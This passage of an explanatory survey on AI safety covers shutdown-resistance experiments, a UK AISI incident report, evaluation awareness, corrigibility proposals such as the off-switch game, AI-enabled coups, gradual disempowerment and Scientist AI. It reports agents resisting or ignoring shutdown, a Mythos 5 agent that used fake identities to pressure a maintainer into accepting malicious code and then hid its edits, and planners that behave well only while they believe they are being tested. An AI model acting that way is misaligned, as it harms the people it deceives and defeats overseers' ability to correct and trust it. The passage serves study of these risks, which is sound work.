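The last two rows are hard to explain if the model wanted above all to survive. In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning about finishing the task or saving its progress. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting entirely, in 500 runs each. The researchers conclude that the test shows a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions but has too many confounding factors to be evidence of a drive to survive.

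One commenter objected that this explanation concedes the main point, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is pursuing an instrumental goal, and the clearer prompt merely gave it a stronger reason to comply. Another noted that a model may avoid shutdown to finish a particular task, or because training gave it a general tendency to preserve itself. The experiment supports only the first possibility. Even that is a problem for operators, because nobody can write instructions that settle every conflict between a task and a request to stop.

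### Stopping the right requests

A model may also ignore a shutdown message because the sender is unverified. Agents read web pages and files that strangers can edit, and attackers plant instructions in them (prompt injection). In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents a tool to check whether a request carried their operator's digital signature.

Researchers inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of agents at work and recorded the model's next response. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning about the budget. Combining seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six requests and ten insertion points gave 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on software repairs, 3.6% based on command-line tasks and 1.4% based on real developers' conversations.

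The researchers also ran a smaller version of the command-line tests without the signature tool. In another test, they planted a shutdown request in data that the agent read, and the right response was to carry on.

| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, with signature tool | Same, without the tool | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
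| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that stops whenever anyone tells it to is easy to sabotage. Gemini's low rate of non-compliance is partly due to this kind of indiscriminate stopping. The signature tool reduced non-compliance for six of the seven models, so some of what looked like resistance was probably caution about the sender.

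Verification did not always help. In the developers' conversations, about 61% of non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed the signature. Some models tried to finish their task before stopping. When a budget warning told Kimi K3 to terminate, it hurried instead: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the tests based on software repairs and command-line tasks, most non-compliant responses issued another command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

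### An agent that pressured a software maintainer

In July 2026, AI agents manipulated real people during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Across ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

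In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, triggered the alert that led AISI to stop the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

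The maintainer did not supervise the agent but had a similar role, because the plan needed the maintainer's approval. The agent used both manipulation and concealment, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistent pursuit of the task, made worse in some runs by a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. In other runs, agents went outside the task's limits even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

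AISI can't yet determine to what extent the agent understood that the people were real. The answer matters for judging the model's character but much less for safety, because an agent that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise can still harm them.

### Why passing a test may prove little

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues argued that tests are unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. Cohen's research centre describes a dilemma for testers, who may have to give the agent an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. A real opportunity makes the test itself dangerous, but a capable planner may notice that an opportunity is fake and behave well until it has a real one.

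A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose misbehaviour is worth 1 to the planner in real use and 0 in a test, where its supervisors would catch and correct it. Good behaviour is worth 0.6 in both. If the planner believes with probability p that it is in a test, it misbehaves when

1 − p > 0.6

which means when p is below 40%. A planner that puts p at 90% during tests and 10% in real use passes every test and misbehaves afterwards. A planner that can't tell the difference has the same p in both, so it behaves the same way in both, and the test is informative.

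The argument therefore requires a planner with an objective that favours misbehaviour, enough foresight to wait, and the ability to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* names the resulting difficulty after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who passed drug tests for years while taking banned drugs.

Current models recognise some tests. In an experimental OpenAI training run, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such measurements count only the recognition that a model reveals, so the true rate may be higher.

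A model that recognises a test can look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33% of non-compliant runs without an advance warning and 89% of those with one. Gemini may have tried to get round the notice because it thought the testers wanted it to.

Tests still find serious problems. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that testing advanced models is still useful, but it does not refute Cohen and colleagues, whose argument concerns planners capable enough to hide such behaviour. The better a model is at recognising tests, the less testers can rely on a pass, though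 a failure still gives them evidence they can use.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to identify a test as a test when it was built from real developers' conversations. OpenAI reports that it built tests from failures it had observed in use, and that improving a model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour after release. Neither method gives a planner a real chance to escape control, so the dilemma remains for the most dangerous behaviour.

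### What behaviour in one setting reveals about another

Even without deception, an AI system's behaviour in one setting may not be enough to predict its behaviour in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can infer from a complete record of an agent's decisions and their results. They assume the agent picks whatever its world model predicts will work best, and that these predictions are correct in the setting where people observed it. The observer does not know how the world model works internally.

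One of their examples is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. The numbers below apply the example's probabilities to 100 patients on each treatment.

| Patients | Did well on treatment A | Did well on treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with healthy blood pressure | 20 | 40 |
| 60 with unhealthy blood pressure | 20 | 20 |
| All 100 | 40 | 60 |

The system rates B higher. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The records don't show what the system predicts for the 60 patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed, and they may differ in other ways from the 40 who were already healthy. B's better results in the healthy group therefore don't establish that the system would rate B even higher when everyone takes the second drug.

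At one extreme, it believes that all 60 would do well on A and none on B. It then expects A to help 80 patients and B 40, and it chooses A. At the other extreme, it expects B to help all 100 and A only 20. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen. In general, the lowest possible advantage of B over A is

P(healthy and did well on B) + P(healthy and did badly on A) − 1

In the example this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out that the system will choose A. If 80 patients had been healthy from the start, with all 80 doing well on B and 40 on A, the figure would be 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = +0.2. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose B, because the new situation was already common in the old data.

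The same reasoning applies to supervision if we replace "healthy blood pressure" with "nobody is watching". If the planner believed throughout testing that someone was watching, both probabilities are zero and the formula gives −1, the lowest possible value. The tests then don't rule out any behavior by the planner when it believes nobody is watching.

Bellot and colleagues show that observing an agent in several settings, or knowing something about how the variables affect one another, narrows the range of behaviour the agent might show in a new setting. Uncertainty about the agent's objective widens that range. If the objective could be anything at all, the agent's behaviour in the old setting gives no information about its behaviour in the new one. The same is true if the agent learns that something has changed but the observer has no idea how the agent thinks it changed.

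These limits allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange. Trained systems may generalise in more orderly ways, and Thorstad gives the same answer to arguments that count possible goals. But it is harder to rely on orderly generalisation from watched to unwatched situations, because a capable planner has a specific reason to notice the difference.

### Written reasoning as evidence

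Along with behaviour, a model's written reasoning has been among the best sources of evidence on why models misbehave. The DeepMind researchers found the conflict between task and shutdown by reading Gemini's reasoning. That finding rested only on the model's own account until they confirmed it by changing the instructions and watching the behaviour change.

A model's account of its reasons can be incomplete. Biyani and colleagues sorted non-compliant responses by the reason the model gave, and found that 52% of those from software repairs gave none. They also warn that a stated reason does not establish the actual motive. A model can write a justification that had no influence on its decision.

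A model's written reasoning is likely to become less useful as evidence. If developers train a model to avoid suspicious thoughts in this text, it may learn to leave them out and act as before. Training that rewards short reasoning can produce text that people can't follow, and some designs let a model do more of its thinking in numerical states that never become words. Developers also often withhold the full text from outsiders. Researchers can instead look inside the network directly, as in the studies of Sokoban and rhyming, but they are far from being able to read a large model's plans in full this way.

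### Making a planner indifferent to its off switch

Designers can try to remove a planner's reason to resist shutdown, rather than trying to detect the resistance. One family of methods makes the planner indifferent to whether someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose the planner assigns an expected utility of 10 to continuing to run and 2 to shutting down. The designer adds a bonus of 8 to the shutdown case. Both futures are now worth 10, so the planner gains nothing by blocking the button or by pressing it itself.

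The bonus has to match the planner's estimates. If a new opportunity raises the value of running to 12 and the bonus stays at 8, the planner again prefers to prevent shutdown. If the value falls to 9, it prefers to cause shutdown. An indifferent planner also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button, though Nate Soares and colleagues, who set out the problem in 2015, wanted a system that would tend to do so.

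*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) extends such methods to a terminal that lets people correct an agent's goals as well as stop it. An agent may have an incentive to deceive or attack the people using the terminal. The design partly suppresses this incentive, and in some cases fully suppresses it.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. He proves that an agent with preferences that seem fairly innocuous will reliably interfere whenever it prefers running to being shut down, or the reverse, and that such agents will often give up something they value to do so. For example, if running is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown 9, cutting the chance of a press from 50% to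 10% raises its expected utility from 9.5 to 9.9, so it would give up as much as 0.4 in utility to make that change.

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It prefers collecting three coins in ten minutes to collecting two in ten minutes, but has no preference between a course of events lasting ten minutes and one lasting an hour. This differs from the indifference produced by a bonus, because a small improvement to one option, such as another coin in the longer one, does not make the agent prefer that option.

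Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. They rewarded the agents for choosing at random among the available lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible within each. The agents came close to the best achievable score on both.

Thorstad objects that making an agent neutral about how long it runs reduces its performance too much. Suppose an agent can choose between a short run that yields one coin and a longer run that yields 100. An ordinary agent chooses the longer run, while a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The loss grows with the value of the longer run. It arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, so operators could limit it by controlling the run length themselves. But a months-long project may give the agent many chances to stop early, and an agent with no preference between stopping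 and continuing would do the job poorly.

### The off-switch game

In a third approach, the planner has an incentive to seek supervision because it is uncertain exactly what people want and they can tell it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as the off-switch game. The planner is considering an action that people would value at +1 with probability 0.6 and at −1 otherwise. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

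- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, because the judge permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The planner therefore leaves the off switch alone, since the switch saves it from a mistake it can't recognise by itself.

Real judges make mistakes. If the judge errs with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

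0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

If the judge errs 10% of the time, deferring to the judge is worth 0.5. At an error rate of 40%, deferring is worth 0.2, the same as acting at once. If the judge errs more often than that, the planner would do better to ignore the judge.

Thorstad uses the same idea to answer Thornley's theorem. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system that prefers to keep running may likewise prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. In the game, suppose the judge errs 10% of the time and says "stop". The probability that the action is bad rises from 40% to

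(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

and the planner complies.

The main objection is that this willingness disappears as the planner learns. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p − e. Deferring is better only when

1 − p > e

that is, when the planner considers itself more likely to be wrong than the judge. At p = 0.99, it defers only to a judge who errs less than 1% of the time. If a judge with a 10% error rate says "stop", the planner still believes with a probability of about 92% that the action is good, and it concludes that the judge has made a mistake. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

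If the planner's confidence is justified, people lose little when it stops deferring to them, because its estimate of what they want is more accurate than their own. But if the true human objective is not among the hypotheses it started with, more data will make it more confident in the closest wrong one, and it will treat each objection as human error. A designer could try to prevent this by including a wide range of hypotheses or by setting a minimum level for the planner's uncertainty. Such a minimum makes the planner less useful in the many cases where it is right, and the designer has to choose it without knowing how wrong the planner might be.

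## Consequences when the planner does what its user wants

Suppose a planner does what its user intends, without exploiting omissions in its goal, tampering with its feedback or hiding anything from its supervisors. The user then gets what they want, which may benefit other people greatly or harm them.

### Faster science

A capable planner is especially useful for long projects in which each step depends on earlier results. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes such a project from early drug research. Two of the company's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed minibinders, which are small proteins that attach tightly to a target protein, as many medicines do. Specialists have usually needed weeks or months to do this for each target. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran existing protein-design programs, refined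 the results and selected the best candidates. Staff wrote a long initial prompt. After that, they approved requests such as network access and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific guidance.

Two outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 of the designs. They found 354 that worked, with at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. Mythos Preview's success rate was 26.7% when it worked on many targets at once and 35.1% when it took them one at a time. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10–15%, but this figure comes from a public database of other projects, which may have had harder targets or less computing power. The comparison is closer for RBX1, a protein that a design competition had already used as a target. For that protein, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the competitors'. For another target, the laboratories could not confirm that any of the 90 designs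 worked.

A protein that binds to its target is still far from being a drug. Anthropic acknowledges that many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science. If design takes up one year of a ten-year project, a planner that does it instantly shortens the project by only 10%. The company's second test, in analytical chemistry, also shows how much time is spent waiting. Opus 5 analysed a sample's data in 23 minutes, while the contract laboratory's finished report took four days. A chemist typically needs an hour or less for this analysis, so it accounted for little of the four days.

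### A disputed discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had discovered a new enzyme system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's researchers gave the initial instructions and carried out all the laboratory experiments.

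Anthropic calls the system ART, and nobody yet knows what it does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota geneticist, who found the results interesting but said they do not demonstrate gene editing. No peer-reviewed journal had published the results.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the team had not published its findings but had shared key results with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts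 and that its biologists had no access to them.

Mestre's team may have found the system first even if Claude found it independently. Outsiders cannot check whether Claude did so without knowing what was in its training data and exactly what the researchers asked for, and The Irish Times notes that Anthropic did not describe its precise prompts. The case is therefore better evidence that agents can carry out a long search than that they can make an original discovery. Anthropic says the search would take an expert weeks or months.

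### Users with harmful aims

A planner can also help its user harm other people. Anthropic blocks protein design in its Claude Fable 5 model because the same ability could help someone develop a biological weapon.

In the best-known case of misuse so far, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, hackers used Claude to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed they were working for the Chinese state. Claude did most of the work, including looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers had told Claude that it was working for a security firm and had divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A safeguard that judges each request separately can miss such a plan, because the harm comes from how the user combines the results.

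Persuasion is another skill that works equally well for good and bad causes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

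| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

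The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The result therefore does not depend on the AI planning far ahead, and a user could get much of the benefit from a system that just writes quickly and knows a lot.

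In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again, mostly about ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation. Participants were paid, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to hold most voters' attention for that long. But an AI system can talk to many people at once, and do so again before a vote, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

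### Whether defenders can keep up

The usual reply to worries about misuse is that defenders have the same tools. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from its investigation of the espionage campaign. Software companies can search their own code for weaknesses before releasing it, and they can see the whole program, which attackers often cannot.

Defenders still have to be thorough, because one missed weakness may be enough for an attacker. Suppose a program has 20 serious weaknesses, and the owner finds and fixes each with a probability of 95%. If the chances are independent, the probability that none remains is

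0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

At 99% per weakness, this rises to 82%. Better tools can therefore help defenders a great deal, but only if the defenders install the repairs. A hospital that runs old software may take months to install them, while an attacker can use a newly found weakness the same day. The delay is longer in biology, where a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing.

In politics, rival campaigns with equally good AI persuaders might largely cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems would still gain power, since they could decide which positions their models will argue for.

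### Power without other people's cooperation

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who may refuse or warn others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work. They describe three ways this could happen:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even against the law.
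- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company could train a system to serve them while it appears to serve its users. If the company uses that system to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design before anyone else could respond.

A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer helpers. If it needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the probability that nobody does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI replaces all but five of them, the probability is about 90%. Real people influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but needing fewer people still leaves fewer who might object.

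Making AI systems more obedient does not solve this problem and may make it worse. A planner that always accepts correction from whoever controls it would also accept it from someone who had taken control illegally. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, several institutions to share access to the most capable systems, and AI systems to refuse to help with coups even when their users want them to.

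A coup of this kind would require much physical work, which is a good reason to doubt that one is close. In Anthropic's protein project, the models finished their designs in a day or two, but laboratory testing took weeks. In the enzyme project, human scientists carried out every experiment. Similarly, AI can analyse intelligence and draft orders for an army, but people still drive most vehicles, maintain most weapons and guard most buildings. Governments also replace equipment and staff slowly, which gives legislators and officials time to object.

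A plotter does not have to replace everyone. Small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stood aside, and a leader who already controls the institutions can replace people gradually. Competition between AI developers is probably a better safeguard against exclusive access, as long as no developer gets far ahead, but it would not prevent a president from demanding personal loyalty from systems the government already uses. Nobody is known to have carried out a coup by these means, so the case rests on reasoning about how such a plot could work.

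### Competition among obedient planners

People could also lose influence without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state partly because these depend on human work and thinking. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people are less able to make them do so.

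These changes could reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less need to please voters. If AI systems also produce most of what people read and watch, citizens may find it harder to organise against such a government. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this slow process with the sudden takeovers that much of the earlier literature describes.

Suppose two companies of the same size have equally obedient planners. The first company's managers review every important decision, which slows its growth to 10% a year. The second company's managers let the planner decide, and their company grows by 15% a year. After 20 years, the second company is 2.4 times as large as the first, and the share of their combined business under human review has fallen from 50% to 29%. Both planners have done what their users wanted. The managers of both companies might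 have preferred a rule that required everyone to review decisions, but without one, a company that reviews its decisions falls behind competitors that don't.

The result changes if human review prevents expensive mistakes. If the second company loses half its value in an accident once every ten years, it grows more slowly than the first. Competition therefore pushes people out of decisions only where their involvement costs the company more than it saves. Harm to outsiders affects this calculation only if the company has to pay for it.

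*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people who lose their wages can still own assets. In the example, the second company's shareholders still own it and receive its profits, and they can have an AI system invest the money. If AI systems somehow earned income of their own, governments could tax it. People would also remain the main buyers of films, news and other culture, so their preferences would continue to shape it.

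The essay accepts that income might end up with a small number of owners, but argues that this would concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from everyone. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. Cooperation would be easier because there would be few of them and they would deal with one another repeatedly. The essay's rough guess is that a future in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

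For planners that do what their users want, this objection is convincing when applied to the owners, but it gives little reassurance to people who depend on wages and own almost nothing. A warning may not be enough for the owners either, because the managers of the first company could know exactly what was happening and still be unable to stop it without an agreement.

The most optimistic version of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that the problem develops slowly enough for people to deal with it as it appears. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a reason to expect that they will try. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes matters worse, when societies also notice what is happening to them, form movements and resist. He compares the effect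 of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail.

Resistance would not necessarily make the outcome safe. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruptions may come from social reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself. His evidence is mostly historical analogy, which he offers as a guide to what could happen, not as a forecast. Some forms of resistance also work only while people still have the influence they stand to lose. For example, workers can use a strike to bargain over automation only while their employer still needs them.

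## Using a world model without a free-acting planner

Most remedies for side effects, power-seeking and tampering change what a planner gains by doing harm. Other proposals keep the knowledge of cause and effect but remove or confine the part that chooses actions. For example, a system that only predicted the effects of actions could still tell people what a new drug or dam would do.

These proposals assume that skill at planning can be separated from having goals. People can separate them to some extent. For example, a travel agent can work out the fastest route to Lima without wanting to go there. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded in 2025 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. It aims to build systems with high intelligence and as little as possible of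 the other two. However, the Sokoban network learned to plan although nobody had designed it to, so a system designed without a planner may still learn to plan during training.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They want it to help human scientists, block risky actions by other AI systems, and support research on building more advanced AI safely.

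Bengio thinks that current models acquire hidden goals in training, first by imitating people and then by learning to produce answers that people reward. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a different kind of training:

1. Software labels the training data. It turns most text into records of who claimed what, such as "Ana wrote that this supplement cures colds". Only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts.
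2. The system looks for explanations of each record. It always has to consider whether the claim is true, along with other reasons why someone might have made it.
3. Training moves the system's answers towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follows from its starting assumptions and all the data.
4. Training never rewards an answer for what happens after someone uses it. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

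Suppose the system starts with a 1% probability that the supplement works. It expects to see many enthusiastic posts with a probability of 90% if the supplement works and 60% if it does not, since colds go away by themselves and sellers advertise. After reading such posts, it puts the probability at

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%

If a controlled trial then finds a benefit, and such a result is 16 times as likely when the supplement works as when it doesn't, the probability that it works rises to about 20%. A system that imitated the posts would recommend the supplement.

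Under consequence invariance, developers may not choose between versions of the system by checking how well each version's predictions turned out after release, although they may add those outcomes to the data for a later training run. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would also break the rule.

### How the guardrail decides

To block risky actions, the system compares the probability of a specified harm if an answer or action goes ahead with the probability if it does not. It withholds the answer if

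log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and α is a threshold that the designer sets. With α at 0.1, the rule treats two cases as follows.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 50% | 52% | 0.08 | Release |

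The answer that the rule releases adds 200 times as much probability of harm as the one it withholds. To prevent this, a designer could also limit how much the probability itself rises. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a written answer, but an agent halfway through switching a hospital to backup power needs a safe way to stop.

### A theorem about dangerous predictors

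Training might by accident produce a predictor that underestimates harm in just the pattern that lets a disastrous series of actions through. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of this:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion.

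The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal that favours dangerous predictors. To illustrate a small R, they describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If a random predictor made each error independently with a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

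They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. If the errors are not independent, one mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of advice is harmless, could cause all 10,000 at once, and the share of dangerous predictors might then be close to 1%. Nobody can compute R or C directly. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but a search that found none would not prove the claim.

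The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect predictor will miss it, regardless of computing power. Bengio and colleagues leave such mistakes out of scope, along with deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

### LawZero's results so far

LawZero's published work on Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the labelling software but gives no complete method for meeting them. LawZero has also experimented on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. Since developers use some of these disturbances only in training, a model might learn to tell training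 from real use. The experiments help in judging the risks of current models, but they did not test Scientist AI.

Bengio described two further lines of experiment to the podcaster Robert Wiblin in April 2026. In one, LawZero trains small models from scratch with the new method and compares them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it retrains existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Retraining is faster but loses the mathematical guarantees.

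Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for researchers, computing equipment and an office in Berlin. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

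### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, sets out a more demanding approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification or has at most a certain probability of failing to meet it.

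For example, an AI system might propose a controller for a power grid. Engineers supply equations for the grid, a range of possible weather and demand, and limits that the voltage must stay within. The AI system has to provide a proof that its controller will keep the voltage within those limits, and the verifier rejects the proposal if any step of the proof fails. While the controller runs, a monitor can switch to a simple backup if conditions leave the range that the proof covers.

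This arrangement can let people use a powerful AI system without trusting it. Finding a proof may take great skill, but a small program can check the proof line by line, and people can inspect that program. This avoids one of the main problems of supervision, which is that the supervisor may be less capable than the system it supervises.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million to develop a "gatekeeper" of this kind. The programme has funded mathematical theory, software for writing and checking models, and trial applications in areas such as energy. It has delivered groundwork and early tools, but not a gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent.

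### Whether the world can be specified well enough

A proof about the power grid is only as good as the equations. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a blackout is at most one in a million if the world model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, and a blackout then has a probability of 10%, the total risk is about

0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

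This is 1,000 times the proven figure. Nearly all of it comes from possible errors in the model, so a better proof would not reduce it. Engineers can use several models or allow wide margins of error, but wide margins also rule out many good plans.

The specification may be harder still. Instruments can measure voltage, but not harm to people's health or freedom. Scientist AI lets designers describe the harm in ordinary language and takes account of different interpretations. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Guaranteed safety is therefore more promising for machines whose surroundings engineers already model well than for a planner that deals with markets or politics.

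### Objective-driven AI

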